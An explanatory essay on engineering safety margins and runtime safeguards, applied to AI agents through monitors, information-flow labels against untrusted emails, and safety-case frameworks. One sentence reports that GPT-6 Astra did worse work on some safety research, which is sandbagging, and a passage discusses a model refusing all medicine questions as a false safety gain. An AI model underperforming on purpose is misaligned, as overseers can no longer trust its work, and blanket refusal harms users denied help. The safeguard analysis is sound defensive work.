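Sibly and Walker (1977), in *Structural Accidents and Their Causes*, argued that failures like Tacoma Narrows follow a pattern. The first examples of a new type of structure have generous margins and succeed, so designers make later ones longer or lighter. Eventually an effect that was too small to matter in the early structures becomes critical, and by then few designers remember what the original method assumed. Sibly and Walker cited the collapses of the Dee Bridge in 1847, the Tay Bridge in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907 and Tacoma Narrows in 1940, which are about 30 years apart.

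The Tacoma Narrows Bridge fits this account well. After wind wrecked several suspension bridges in the 19th century, engineers built stiffer decks. By the 1930s, a better theory of how cables and decks share steady loads seemed to justify much slimmer decks. Because the theory was correct about steady loads, it was easier to forget that the older decks had been made stiff to resist wind.

The steel frames fit this pattern less well. The beams, the steel and construction practice changed while the rule for the joints stayed much the same. The success of earlier buildings mattered mainly because it discouraged people from looking for damage, not because it led anyone to lower the joints' safety factor deliberately.

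The claim has weak support as a general law. Sibly and Walker started with famous failures, so their sample can't show how often designers extend a successful method without a disaster. Four accidents also give only three intervals, and someone choosing from a long list of collapses could find other patterns. There are also counterexamples. American engineers designed flat slabs for less than the static moment for about fifty years, which mostly created a risk of cracking and sagging rather than a famous collapse. NASA's advice on thin shells barely changed for half a century despite a good record.

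The argument is more useful as a reason to ask, before extending a method, which effect the original tests ignored and whether the extension makes it larger. For instance, if the shop tested its model only on single emails but now lets it manage an account for months, an error that the model stores in its notes can affect hundreds of later decisions, which the original tests could not measure.

### Thin shells and the lowest test result

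A rocket's fuel tank has very thin walls for its width, so it may buckle under compression long before the metal fails. An empty drinks can behaves similarly. It may support a person who steps on it carefully, but a small dent in the side can make it collapse.

For a perfect cylinder, the classical theory gives the buckling stress as

*σ = 0.605 × E × t/R,*

where E is the stiffness of the material, t is the thickness of the wall and R is the radius. An aluminium cylinder with a radius 500 times its wall thickness should buckle at about 85 megapascals. From the 1920s onwards, real cylinders usually buckled at much lower stresses. Researchers traced much of the difference to small deviations from a perfect shape, but the computers of the time couldn't calculate their effect. Engineers therefore multiplied the theoretical strength by a knockdown factor, which they chose so that the result lay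 near the bottom of the test data.

Hilburger, in *Developing the Next Generation Shell Buckling Design Factors and Technologies*, gives NASA's formula. For a plain cylinder under compression it reduces to

*γ = 1 − 0.901 × (1 − e^(−√(R/t)/16)).*

| Radius divided by wall thickness | Knockdown factor γ |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.58 |
| 500 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 |

The designer of the aluminium cylinder could therefore count on only about 27 of the theoretical 85 megapascals. Most of the factor corrects a theory known to be wrong about real cylinders, so it is not a safety factor in the usual sense, and designers apply a safety factor as well.

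Large rockets usually have ribs or rings that stiffen the wall and make small flaws less important. One NASA guide from the 1960s recommended a knockdown factor of 0.75 for these stiffened shells, while another report from the same period recommended 0.65. If theory predicted that a tank would buckle at 1,000 tonnes, the permitted load would be 750 tonnes under the first and 650 under the second. The two documents shared an author, but their factors differed because each took a lower bound from a different collection of tests.

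Hilburger found that the records behind both numbers were uneven. Two of the reports behind the 0.65 contained odd results and too little information to explain them. In one, cylinders had buckled at loads about 20% lower than similar cylinders in other tests. A former engineer recalled an argument at his company about whether to publish the results in the other. The 0.75 may instead be too high, since Hilburger's summary of the tests behind it includes results as low as 0.70.

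If engineers base the factor on the lowest test result, another test can lower it but never raise it, so testing more cylinders may leave them with a more pessimistic rule. Under Annex D, by contrast, more tests with the same average and scatter let an engineer claim more strength.

Using a single factor for many designs can lead an engineer to choose the weaker one. Suppose theory gives design A a strength of 100 and design B a strength of 110. A is less sensitive to flaws, so it keeps 95% of its theoretical strength, while B keeps only 80%. Their true strengths are 95 and 88. Applying a factor of 0.65 to both gives permitted loads of 65 and 71.5. Both loads are conservative, but they wrongly make B look stronger than A.

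Certified scores can mislead developers in the same way if a verifier's bounds are tighter for one network than for another.

### How NASA tested better analysis

In 2007 NASA began the Shell Buckling Knockdown Factor Project to replace the old factors with ones based on modern computer analysis. The basic procedure is as follows:

1. Engineers measure the actual shape and thickness of a test cylinder, including the flaws left by manufacture.
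2. They put those measurements into a computer model and predict how the cylinder will deform and when it will buckle.
3. They compress the real cylinder until it buckles, and compare the result with the prediction.
4. Once the model has proved accurate, they use it to calculate factors for other cylinders, given the flaws that their manufacturing process might produce.

In 2011 the project crushed an aluminium-lithium cylinder more than 8 metres wide, about the size of a real fuel tank, with a force of almost a million pounds. Tests this large are expensive, so the aim is to run a few to check the model and then use it for the remaining designs.

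NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020) was the first revision of the main guide since 1968. It still describes the traditional factors, but adds a method that combines theory with test data and another based mainly on detailed computer analysis. It is a guideline, so a project must follow it only if the project's own requirements include it. NASA engineers have estimated that new factors could make composite sandwich shells (two thin skins around a light core) 4% to 19% lighter, which would allow a rocket to carry a larger payload.

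The new method doesn't lower the margin for every shell. Hilburger warns that some old tests used cylinders whose skin buckled locally before the whole cylinder failed. These cylinders may have been less sensitive to flaws, so a factor taken from them could be too optimistic for other designs. An analysis-based factor assumes that manufacturers keep flaws within stated limits, and someone has to check that they do. A designer who gives up some unexplained strength therefore needs better information about the finished shell.

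### Why regulators relaxed a conservative nuclear calculation

A nuclear reactor continues to produce heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to supply more water before the fuel overheats. American rules require the calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to stay below 2,200°F, or about 1,200°C.

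In 1974 regulators knew little about how well emergency cooling would work, so they prescribed a deliberately pessimistic calculation in a document called Appendix K. Operators had to assume, among other things, that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power, that the fuel produced 20% more decay heat than the standard figure, and that the most damaging single equipment failure occurred at the same time. Experiments later showed that the calculation overestimated the peak temperature by hundreds of degrees Fahrenheit.

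The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) changed the rule in 1988. It explained in the Federal Register (1988) that the prescribed calculation was conservative but did not accurately describe what would happen in an accident, and might lead to worse cooling systems and operating procedures. Operators could now use a realistic calculation if they compared it with experiments, estimated its uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. The NRC had already accepted the 95th percentile as high enough.

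Suppose the old method gives a peak temperature of 2,150°F, which is 50 degrees below the limit. A realistic calculation for the same plant gives a best estimate of 1,600°F and a 95% chance that the true figure is below 1,850°F. That leaves a margin of 350 degrees, even after allowing for uncertainty. The operator could use some of that margin to run the reactor at higher power.

The NRC expected power increases of about 5% at most. It estimated that an increase of that size would save $18 million to $127 million over time, depending on the plant. One critic argued that the change was illegal because its only purpose was to save money, and that there was nothing wrong with large margins. The NRC replied that safety factors exist because of uncertainty, so it was appropriate to reduce them as the uncertainty shrank.

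That reply is reasonable only if the remaining uncertainty is well understood, and in 1988 the methods for estimating it were mostly new. Two groups of outside reviewers were generally favourable, but some reviewers doubted that anyone could demonstrate the NRC's own method completely. The NRC went ahead partly because a large pipe was so unlikely to break that the choice of method would have little effect on public risk. It also kept Appendix K as an option, so operators who didn't need the extra room could avoid the cost of a new analysis.

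### How caution about one accident can increase another risk

The Appendix K limits restricted how operators could arrange fuel. They capped power in the hottest part of the core, which made it harder to reduce power near the edge without losing output. Neutrons from fuel near the edge strike the steel vessel around the core and gradually make it brittle, and a brittle vessel may crack if cold water enters suddenly. The 1988 notice points out that a less restrictive calculation would let fuel designers reduce the number of neutrons reaching the vessel wall, which would lower the risk of this other accident.

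The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had already shown another problem. A relief valve stuck open, causing a small leak. Operators misread their instruments, thought the system had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted.

Small leaks are more likely than the sudden break of a large pipe, but the large break usually set the limits in the safety calculation. After the accident, regulators asked the industry to make its models of small breaks more realistic. Operators need to know what the instruments will probably show and how quickly conditions will change. A calculation that deliberately exaggerates the temperature can establish that the cooling system is large enough, but it may be a poor basis for training operators to use that system.

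It is uncertain how much harm the old rule did. The NRC thought the safety benefits of changing it were substantial but found them hard to quantify. It also accepted that operators might use the new rule to reduce the capacity of their cooling systems, and that the overall effect on safety would differ between plants. Nobody counted accidents that Appendix K had caused, so the case for the change rests mainly on plausible mechanisms.

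A similar trade-off can arise when a developer makes a model refuse all questions about medicines. The model will never state a wrong dose, but some users will rely on worse advice from other sources. The refusal looks safe if the developer counts only the model's own errors.

### Why errors in the safe direction still matter

Operators asked the NRC to require reports only of errors that had made their calculations too optimistic. The NRC refused, because a large error in either direction raises doubts about the whole model. Under the 1988 rule, operators must report within 30 days any errors or changes that shift the calculated peak temperature by more than 50°F. They report smaller ones once a year.

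The operator must add up the sizes of corrections, whether they raise or lower the temperature. If one correction raises it by 40 degrees and another lowers it by 35, the net change is 5, but the operator must count it as 75 and report it promptly. Two large errors that happen to balance are poor evidence that the model works, and the next correction might remove only one of them.

Appendix K itself contained a hidden error. It listed a formula for how quickly water and steam carry heat away from the fuel, and later research found that the formula was too optimistic under some conditions. The NRC removed the formula from the list but let operators keep using it in already approved models, because pessimistic assumptions elsewhere in those models more than made up for the error. Once changes to a model had lowered the calculated temperature by 50 degrees or more, the operator would have to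 stop using the formula under the conditions where it was too optimistic. Otherwise, operators could have removed the pessimistic assumptions one by one until nothing offset the error.

AI developers could treat their evaluations in the same way. Suppose an automatic grader wrongly marks 3% of good replies as harmful and misses a similar number of harmful ones. The reported failure rate may be almost exactly right, but the grader is unreliable, and the rate could become badly wrong if a new model changes only one kind of error.

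### A margin without a recorded reason

In 2000 the NRC reconsidered the assumption that a reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power. New ultrasonic flow meters could measure power more accurately, and one operator had already obtained an exemption. The original rule stated that the extra 2% allowed for "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", which suggested that the margin might cover other uncertainties too.

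*Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (NRC, 2000) reports that the agency searched the records of the original hearings and found no specific basis for the 2% power margin. The NRC concluded that the margin covered only measurement error, and let operators use a smaller one if they could show that their instruments justified it. Each 1% of power changes the calculated peak temperature by only about 15°F, so removing the whole margin would use up about 30°F of the hundreds of degrees of known conservatism.

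The decision was fairly safe because other margins were so large. If this margin had been the main one, regulators would have had to either keep a number that nobody could explain or remove protection without knowing its purpose. To avoid the same problem, a developer who caps refunds at £50 a day should record whether the cap is meant to limit fraud, the model's mistakes or both. Otherwise a manager who later installs better fraud detection may raise the cap without realising that it also limits the model's mistakes.

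The industry also suggested that a plant with measurement errors above 2% could use other pessimistic assumptions in Appendix K to offset the excess. The NRC refused to let operators trade one margin against another. Operators had to either follow all of the prescribed method or calculate all the important uncertainties together under the 1988 alternative.

In 2026 the NRC proposed a much broader revision, which *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes as perhaps the most consequential in a generation. The proposal follows a presidential order of May 2025, and *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that it would apply to existing plants as well as new ones. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, applicants could propose risk-based or performance-based alternatives to many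 prescriptive criteria. Operators could also change some calculation methods without prior review if they had an acceptable programme for validating their models and quantifying uncertainty.

The proposal would extend the 1988 approach but weaken one of its checks. In 1988, the NRC said twenty years of experience had shown that the most effective way to review a new calculation was independent analysis with independent methods. Under the proposal, the regulator would more often judge the operator's process for checking models instead of each new method.

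### Who had the evidence, and who acted on it?

| Case | Who had relevant evidence | What triggered the change | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welded steel frames | Researchers with poor test results and inspectors who had seen early cracks | The Northridge earthquake | Near-full-size tests replaced trust in one prescribed joint |
| Tacoma Narrows | Engineers who knew how wind had wrecked earlier bridges | The collapse | Designers began to study how wind makes a deck move |
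| Thin shells | NASA and its contractors | Better analysis and demand for lighter rockets | A new method, which can justify different factors |
| Core cooling, 1988 | The NRC and the nuclear industry | Research and the cost of operating restrictions | A realistic method alongside the old one |
| Reactor power margin, 2000 | Operators and makers of flow meters | Better instruments and requests for exemptions | The number, where measurements justified it |

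Only the last change mainly adjusted a number. In the other cases, the old calculation omitted something important or described it badly, and changing the factor would not have fixed that. This is also why the same research can justify a larger margin for one design and a smaller one for another.

In both cases where rules became stricter, there were some warning signs before the failure, but nobody with enough influence had a strong reason to pursue them. Where rules became more flexible, large organisations could save money or mass, and they paid for years of research. Most of the general comments on the NRC's 1987 core-cooling proposal came from the nuclear industry, and nearly all of those supported it. These incentives don't make the research wrong, but they do make evidence for reducing a margin likely to reach regulators sooner than evidence for increasing it.

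The imbalance may be greater in AI, because developers hold most of the data about their own models and earn more if they can release those models with fewer restrictions. A regulator that wants to hear about both kinds of error could copy the NRC's reporting rule. Developers would have to report any correction that changed a measured failure rate by more than a fixed amount, whether the rate went up or down. They would also have to add up the sizes of the corrections, so that increases and decreases didn't cancel out. But this rule would cover only errors already found, so the regulator would also have to pay people outside the company to look for failures.

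## Can a certified safeguard be combined with an uncertified model?

Developers can sometimes combine a certifiable method with a heuristic by letting the heuristic run and having a small certifiable program control which of its actions take effect. The shop's daily cap on refunds is a crude example, because ordinary software can enforce it whatever the model writes. Engineers call the general technique runtime assurance because the safeguard works while the system is running.

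### Sha's Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the idea in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of sorting a list. Suppose a developer has a slow sorting program with a proof of correctness and a fast one without a proof. The developer can use the fast one safely as follows:

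1. The fast program may rearrange the items in the list, but the surrounding software stops it from changing, adding or deleting any.
2. A verified checker reads through the result to confirm that it is in order.
3. If the result is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the list instead.

The final list is always correct, however badly the fast program behaves. At worst, the user waits for the time limit to expire and then for the slow program to finish.

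Cars and aircraft need a different check, because there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's Simplex architecture checks whether a simple, trusted controller could still recover control after the command. If it could, the command goes ahead, even if it is a poor one. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses rules from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

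### How much freedom does the learned driver get?

Suppose a learned driver is steering a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The brakes are guaranteed to slow the car by at least 5 m/s², and the safeguard takes 0.1 seconds to react. With speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the stopping distance is

*d = vt + v²/2a = 20 × 0.1 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 2 + 40 = 42 m.*

The monitor therefore lets the learned driver give any command while the gap exceeds 42 m. At 42 m, it switches control to a program that only brakes. The proof covers every command the learned driver could have given before the switch, so nobody has to analyse its network.

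If the brakes could guarantee 8 m/s², the stopping distance would be 27 m. Many cars can brake that hard on a dry road, but a designer who has to allow for wet roads may be able to guarantee only 5 m/s². That conservative assumption adds 15 m to the calculated stopping distance, so on a dry road the safeguard will sometimes override the learned driver when the car still has plenty of room to stop. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the uncertified controller's freedom depends on how much of the fallback's actual working range engineers can prove.

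A monitor that reliably measured the road's grip could use the 27 m limit in dry weather, but the guarantee would then depend on that measurement too. The calculation also has to allow for what the learned driver does during the 0.1-second delay. If the driver can accelerate at 3 m/s² in that time, the safe gap rises to about 43.2 m.

The guarantee fails if its assumptions are false. On an icy road where braking is limited to 3 m/s², a car that starts 42 m from the obstacle will hit it at more than 12 m/s.

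### What the aviation standard requires

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) applies runtime assurance to aircraft, mainly drones. It surrounds the untrusted function with an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch, and one or more recovery functions. The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the real safety limit, so the recovery function has time to work. In the car example, the trigger is a gap of 42 m and the real limit is a gap of zero.

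The standard's central rule concerns coverage:

*coverage = D_M ∩ D_R.*

The safeguard covers only conditions in which the monitor can detect misbehaviour and the recovery function can keep the system safe. The designer must ensure that the system is used only in those conditions. Suppose a drone's monitor can detect a failing motor anywhere, but its only recovery function is to land immediately. The safeguard then covers the drone over empty fields but not over a crowded street.

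Designers must also count every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. ASTM advises them to keep the false alarm rate acceptable, prevent rapid switching back and forth, and avoid using a safeguard to excuse a poorly designed function.

The safeguard's own components must be "assured", meaning there is enough evidence that they meet an acceptable level of rigour. That evidence needn't be a mathematical proof, so a safeguard that complies with the standard may be a heuristic.

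Aviation has no finished standard for certifying learned components directly. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for supervising AI agents in engineering, lists the joint standard from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE as still in development. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends runtime safeguards partly because complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible.

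### Results in the air

The safeguard with the best record, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), supervises human pilots. It predicts a fighter jet's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't respond, the system rolls the aircraft upright, climbs steeply and then returns control. ASTM uses this kind of system as an example of runtime assurance, with the pilot as the untrusted function.

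Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that tests up to 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights, with no failures. By the 3/n rule, that supports a failure rate below about 0.18% in similar conditions. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system has saved at least 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014.

The system's designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. The system therefore waits until the last moment to act, which leaves pilots free to fly low. It also depends on accurate satellite positions and terrain data, so it could fail to prevent a crash into a hill that is missing from its map.

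The Air Force has also tested AI pilots in the X-62A, a modified F-16. Its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the trips disengage the experimental controller, stabilise the aircraft and hand it to a human safety pilot. The Air Force had proved this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when engineers added AI in 2022. Edwards Air Force Base says the safety pilots never had to use their own switch to disengage the AI during the later AI dogfights.

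In April 2026 an AI agent flew the X-62A using live data from an infrared sensor. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a real jet in eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel programme that tested improved rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators. Neither account reports how often a safeguard intervened. The accounts therefore show that the AI could do the task, but not how much of the safety came from the agent, the automatic limits or the human on board.

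### Results on the road and in simulation

There is less evidence from road vehicles. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that checks the paths the learned driver proposes. NVIDIA runs a conventional safety system alongside a learned system in a Mercedes-Benz car. Both descriptions come from the companies themselves, and neither measures how much the safety layers contribute.

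*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reports a small trial in which a human driver tried to race a real car around an oval track while a safeguard adjusted the steering and power. The car stayed on the track, even when the driver misjudged a turn. But the safeguard was itself learned, so the trial is evidence for a heuristic rather than for a certified safeguard.

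A simulation shows more clearly what drawbacks a safeguard has and what happens outside its scope. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) trained a small racing car on gentle left-hand corners and tested it on tracks with sharper ones. The safeguard intervened whenever the car risked becoming unable to stop safely. Each version drove 60 laps with normal grip and 60 on a slippery track, where the safeguard still assumed normal grip.

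| Safeguard | Crashes, normal grip | Lap time, normal grip | Crashes, slippery track |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 |
| Cautious | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 |
| Permissive | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 |
| Adjusted to the learned driver's confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 |

With normal grip, every safeguard prevented all crashes, as expected from the proof. Laps with a safeguard took about 30% longer than the 15 laps the unprotected car completed, though those 15 may not have been typical. The proof no longer applied on the slippery track, but the cautious version still prevented crashes because it had an extra margin, which the permissive version lacked.

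The adjustable version became more cautious when the learned driver's confidence fell. It worked well here partly because sharp corners, where the lack of grip mattered most, were also unfamiliar to the driver. The confidence measure couldn't detect grip itself, so a patch of ice on a familiar straight might have left the safeguard in its permissive setting.

### Information-flow control for AI agents

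For an AI agent that handles emails and payments, a safeguard can restrict which information can influence the agent's actions. Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to data and carrying them along as the system uses the data. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of label. Confidentiality labels track how sensitive data is, and secret data must not reach unauthorised people. Integrity labels track how far the system should trust data, and untrusted data must not influence actions that require trusted data.

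A result that depends on several pieces of data takes the strictest label among them. If a model reads an untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards in that conversation counts as untrusted, because nobody can tell which words influenced the output. This rule is very conservative, but it lets developers prove things about the system without predicting what the model will do.

CaMeL, a leading design, separates planning from reading. As *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains, a program tracks where each value came from and checks the rules whenever the agent tries to use a tool. The shop could use a similar design:

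1. A planning model sees the manager's instructions but not the customer's email. It writes a plan to find the order and issue a refund.
2. A second model reads the email and extracts an order number. It has no access to any tools, and the number carries an "untrusted" label.
3. Ordinary software looks up the order's price and the card that paid for it.
4. Before any payment, a checker outside both models decides whether the labels permit it.

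Under the strict rule, the checker would block even this refund. The price came from the shop's own records, but the email determined which order the software looked up, so the price is untrusted too. The manager has to add an exception. For example, an email may select an order from the sender's own account, but the refund may go only to the original card and may not exceed the price. A customer who lies about a broken parcel can still get a refund under this exception, because a label records where a claim came from, not whether it is true.

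### What the proof covers

The usual guarantee is called noninterference. If the trusted data stay the same and the program always finishes, then

*Pr[action | u] = Pr[action | u′]*

for every protected action and any two untrusted texts u and u′. Changing the email can't change the probability of the action. Certificates for a network's own answers usually cover only small changes to an input, whereas this one covers every email that anyone could write.

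Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, proved a version of this for every program in a small language for building agents, including programs that a model writes while it is working. They checked the proofs in Lean, and the proofs apply directly to the software that calls the model. Their version allows for programs that may not finish, so someone might still learn something from whether a program finishes. Developers can also write explicit exceptions, all of which a reviewer can find in the code. An exception about trust doesn't weaken the guarantee about secrecy.

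### Security and task completion

Garby and colleagues tested an agent on a standard set of banking tasks. It resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs and was about as useful as CaMeL with its policy checks turned off. Turning those checks on halves CaMeL's usefulness. This suggests that a provable design can avoid much of that loss, at least on these tasks. The two failures show that a proof about information flows doesn't guarantee that every permitted action is harmless.

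In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) built a safeguard for private information called FlowSeal. It examines every attempt to write or share data, even if the agent hasn't identified the data as sensitive. Across the tests, it limited leaks to 0–3.3% of protected items. Agents using it completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of five defences that relied on instructions to the model. In a test on an agent connected to live email and document accounts, FlowSeal's leak rate was 0%, compared with 34.7% for an earlier defence.

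FlowSeal still uses a language model to judge whether a proposed message reveals a protected record. That model works separately from the main conversation, and the agent can't skip the check, but its judgement is a heuristic. Fixed rules alone have trouble with this decision. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) notes that they can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved destination, but not from telling an approved one too much. For example, the shop's courier needs a customer's address but doesn't need to know that the parcel contains medicine.

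### When labels spread too far

Strict labels can make an agent useless by spreading to almost everything it does. Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent reads a sensitive document at step 3. If it remembers the document, steps 3 to 10 all carry the label, and the checker may block harmless actions. If the agent read the document at step 9 instead, only steps 9 and 10 would carry the label.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this problem without language models. They generated random tasks, divided the steps among several agents, and counted the share of steps that carried a sensitive label. Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly, because no intermediary picked up the label. With five agents and four sensitive steps out of 20, the share of labeled steps was about five percentage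 points higher when messages went through a central agent than when agents communicated directly.

Using more agents also reduced the spread, but it created more connections to monitor. Five agents that can all talk to one another have 10 connections, while 20 agents have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents helped too. None of these arrangements solved the problem completely, so developers also need safe ways to remove labels. The simulation counted restricted steps, not failed tasks, and a real checker might allow many of those steps.

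*APPA* (2026) proposes reading untrusted data in a separate branch that can return only an answer of a fixed form. If the shop's agent needs to know whether a customer wants a refund or a replacement, the branch could be limited to returning "refund" or "replacement". The answer might still be wrong, but it couldn't contain a new bank account number. The method works less well when the agent needs the full text, for example to answer a detailed complaint.

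### Conditions for a safe combination

A monitor must recognise danger while there is still time to act. The braking program needs 42 m of warning, and a payment checker must see each payment before it leaves the account. The monitor must also be reliable. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that if a probabilistic guard correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, attackers can exploit the other 1%. A second language model may therefore be a useful monitor, but it doesn't make the combination certifiable.

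The rules may also have to change with each task. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to comment on one issue in a software project, which requires permission to write in one comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, which requires only permission to read. If a model works out the permissions from each request, its mistakes can cause even a verified checker to enforce the wrong rules.

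The safeguard also needs a safe fallback. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, so Auto GCAS climbs instead. Sha discusses a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers after surgery. The patient is an unverified controller, but the pump as a whole still has to be safe. Limiting the dose can work because refusing another dose leaves the patient in pain but prevents a fatal overdose. The same limit could be deadly on a pump delivering a drug that keeps the patient's heart beating.

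Finally, the monitor needs trustworthy inputs, and the model must not be able to alter the monitor or the fallback. If the refund model can edit the shop's order records, a checker that compares refunds with those records offers little protection. The shop should give the model read-only access or have the checker use a separate copy.

### Which AI uses meet the conditions?

| Use | Danger recognisable in time? | Safe fallback? | Trustworthy inputs? |
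|---|---|---|---|
| Slow delivery robot | Usually, from the distance to obstacles | Stop | Yes, if the sensors work |
| Refund payments | Yes, for the amount and the card | Hold the payment for staff | Yes, if the model can't edit the records |
| Medical advice | Only for some facts, such as maximum doses | Sometimes, if a doctor is available soon | Often only the user's own account |
| Persuasion | Often not until it has worked | Stopping doesn't undo the effect | No direct measure of what the person believes |
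| Open-ended research | Rarely, for new ideas | Stopping works for equipment, but not for ideas already shared | Often only the model's own report |

Under ASTM's rule, the uses in the last three rows have little coverage, because most situations lack the monitor, the fallback or both. Developers can still certify parts of these uses.

A medical checker could compare every dose in a reply with an official maximum and withhold the reply if any dose exceeds it. That would prevent one kind of error, but it wouldn't establish that the drug suits the patient, who may not have mentioned an allergy. Sending the question to a doctor instead is safe only if the doctor can answer in time.

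Persuasion is harder to guard against because the harm may build up over hundreds of messages, none of which crosses a clear limit. The monitor can check the messages but not what the person has come to believe, and ending the conversation doesn't restore their earlier views. A developer could use information-flow control to keep personal data away from a model that writes political messages. The model would then find it harder to tailor a message to someone's fears, but it could still mislead people with a message written for everyone.

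In research, physical actions are the easiest part to control. A checker can ensure that a laboratory robot uses only approved chemicals, and can stop the robot if the model requests anything else. But it can't verify that the model's conclusions are sound or that the model performed as well as it could. When GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research, for example, a rule against dangerous actions would not have corrected the lack of effort. Sha's sorting system can fall back on a slower program that does the same job, but nobody has a simple, verified program that can do open-ended research.

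Mathematical research comes much closer to Sha's example when the result is a formal proof. The AI can search by any method, a proof checker rejects any invalid step, and the safe fallback is to leave the theorem unproved.

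## What should an AI safety case require of each kind of method?

A developer who puts a certified safeguard around an uncertified model still has to show that the whole system is acceptably safe. The safety case will usually contain both proofs and test results. As of December 2026, the main AI rules and company frameworks leave it mostly to the developer to decide what each must include and how much it should count.

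### Current rules and company frameworks

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed text on margins. It sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their safety obligations under the EU's AI Act. A statement in *AI Act Documents* by the experts who led the drafting describes the Code as voluntary, so a company may comply with the Act in some other way.

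A company that signs the Code agrees to define measurable levels of risk and to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. That judgement must include a safety margin, which has to allow for three problems:

- The danger may grow after the assessment, for example because the model becomes more capable.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because testers failed to bring out everything the model could do.
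- The safeguards may fail, for example because someone finds a way around them.

The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no number or unit for it. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, uses the same word in a template for company frameworks. Companies also decide for themselves how much risk to accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they must at least set their criteria in advance, which stops them from relaxing them just before a release.

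The Code's eight examples of safeguards include "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", as well as filtering data and training a model to refuse requests. The Code therefore counts proofs as safeguards, but it applies the same rule on margins to every safeguard and doesn't say whether a proof would justify a smaller margin.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is looser. It lists dangerous capabilities and recommends that developers whose models have any of them make "a strong argument" that catastrophe won't follow. Anthropic thinks it is too early to specify which tests or safeguards the argument needs. Its suggestions include capability tests, monitoring and restrictions that are hard to get around, but Anthropic says it cannot guarantee success against attackers who keep adapting. The recommendations don't distinguish proved safeguards from tested ones.

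Anthropic doesn't promise to follow all the recommendations if its competitors don't. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment, though the company can still choose to pause. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

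Google DeepMind and OpenAI also define capability levels that trigger stronger safeguards. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind commits to reviewing a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of these levels. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group assesses whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Both companies rely mainly on evaluations, red-teaming and monitoring, and neither framework has separate requirements for proofs.

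Feakins and colleagues compare such levels with the safety integrity levels used in other industries. In those industries, a risk assessment determines how much a safeguard must reduce the risk, and industry standards usually define the levels, whereas AI developers write their own.

Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with US President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest. Reuters reported that the companies will hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post).

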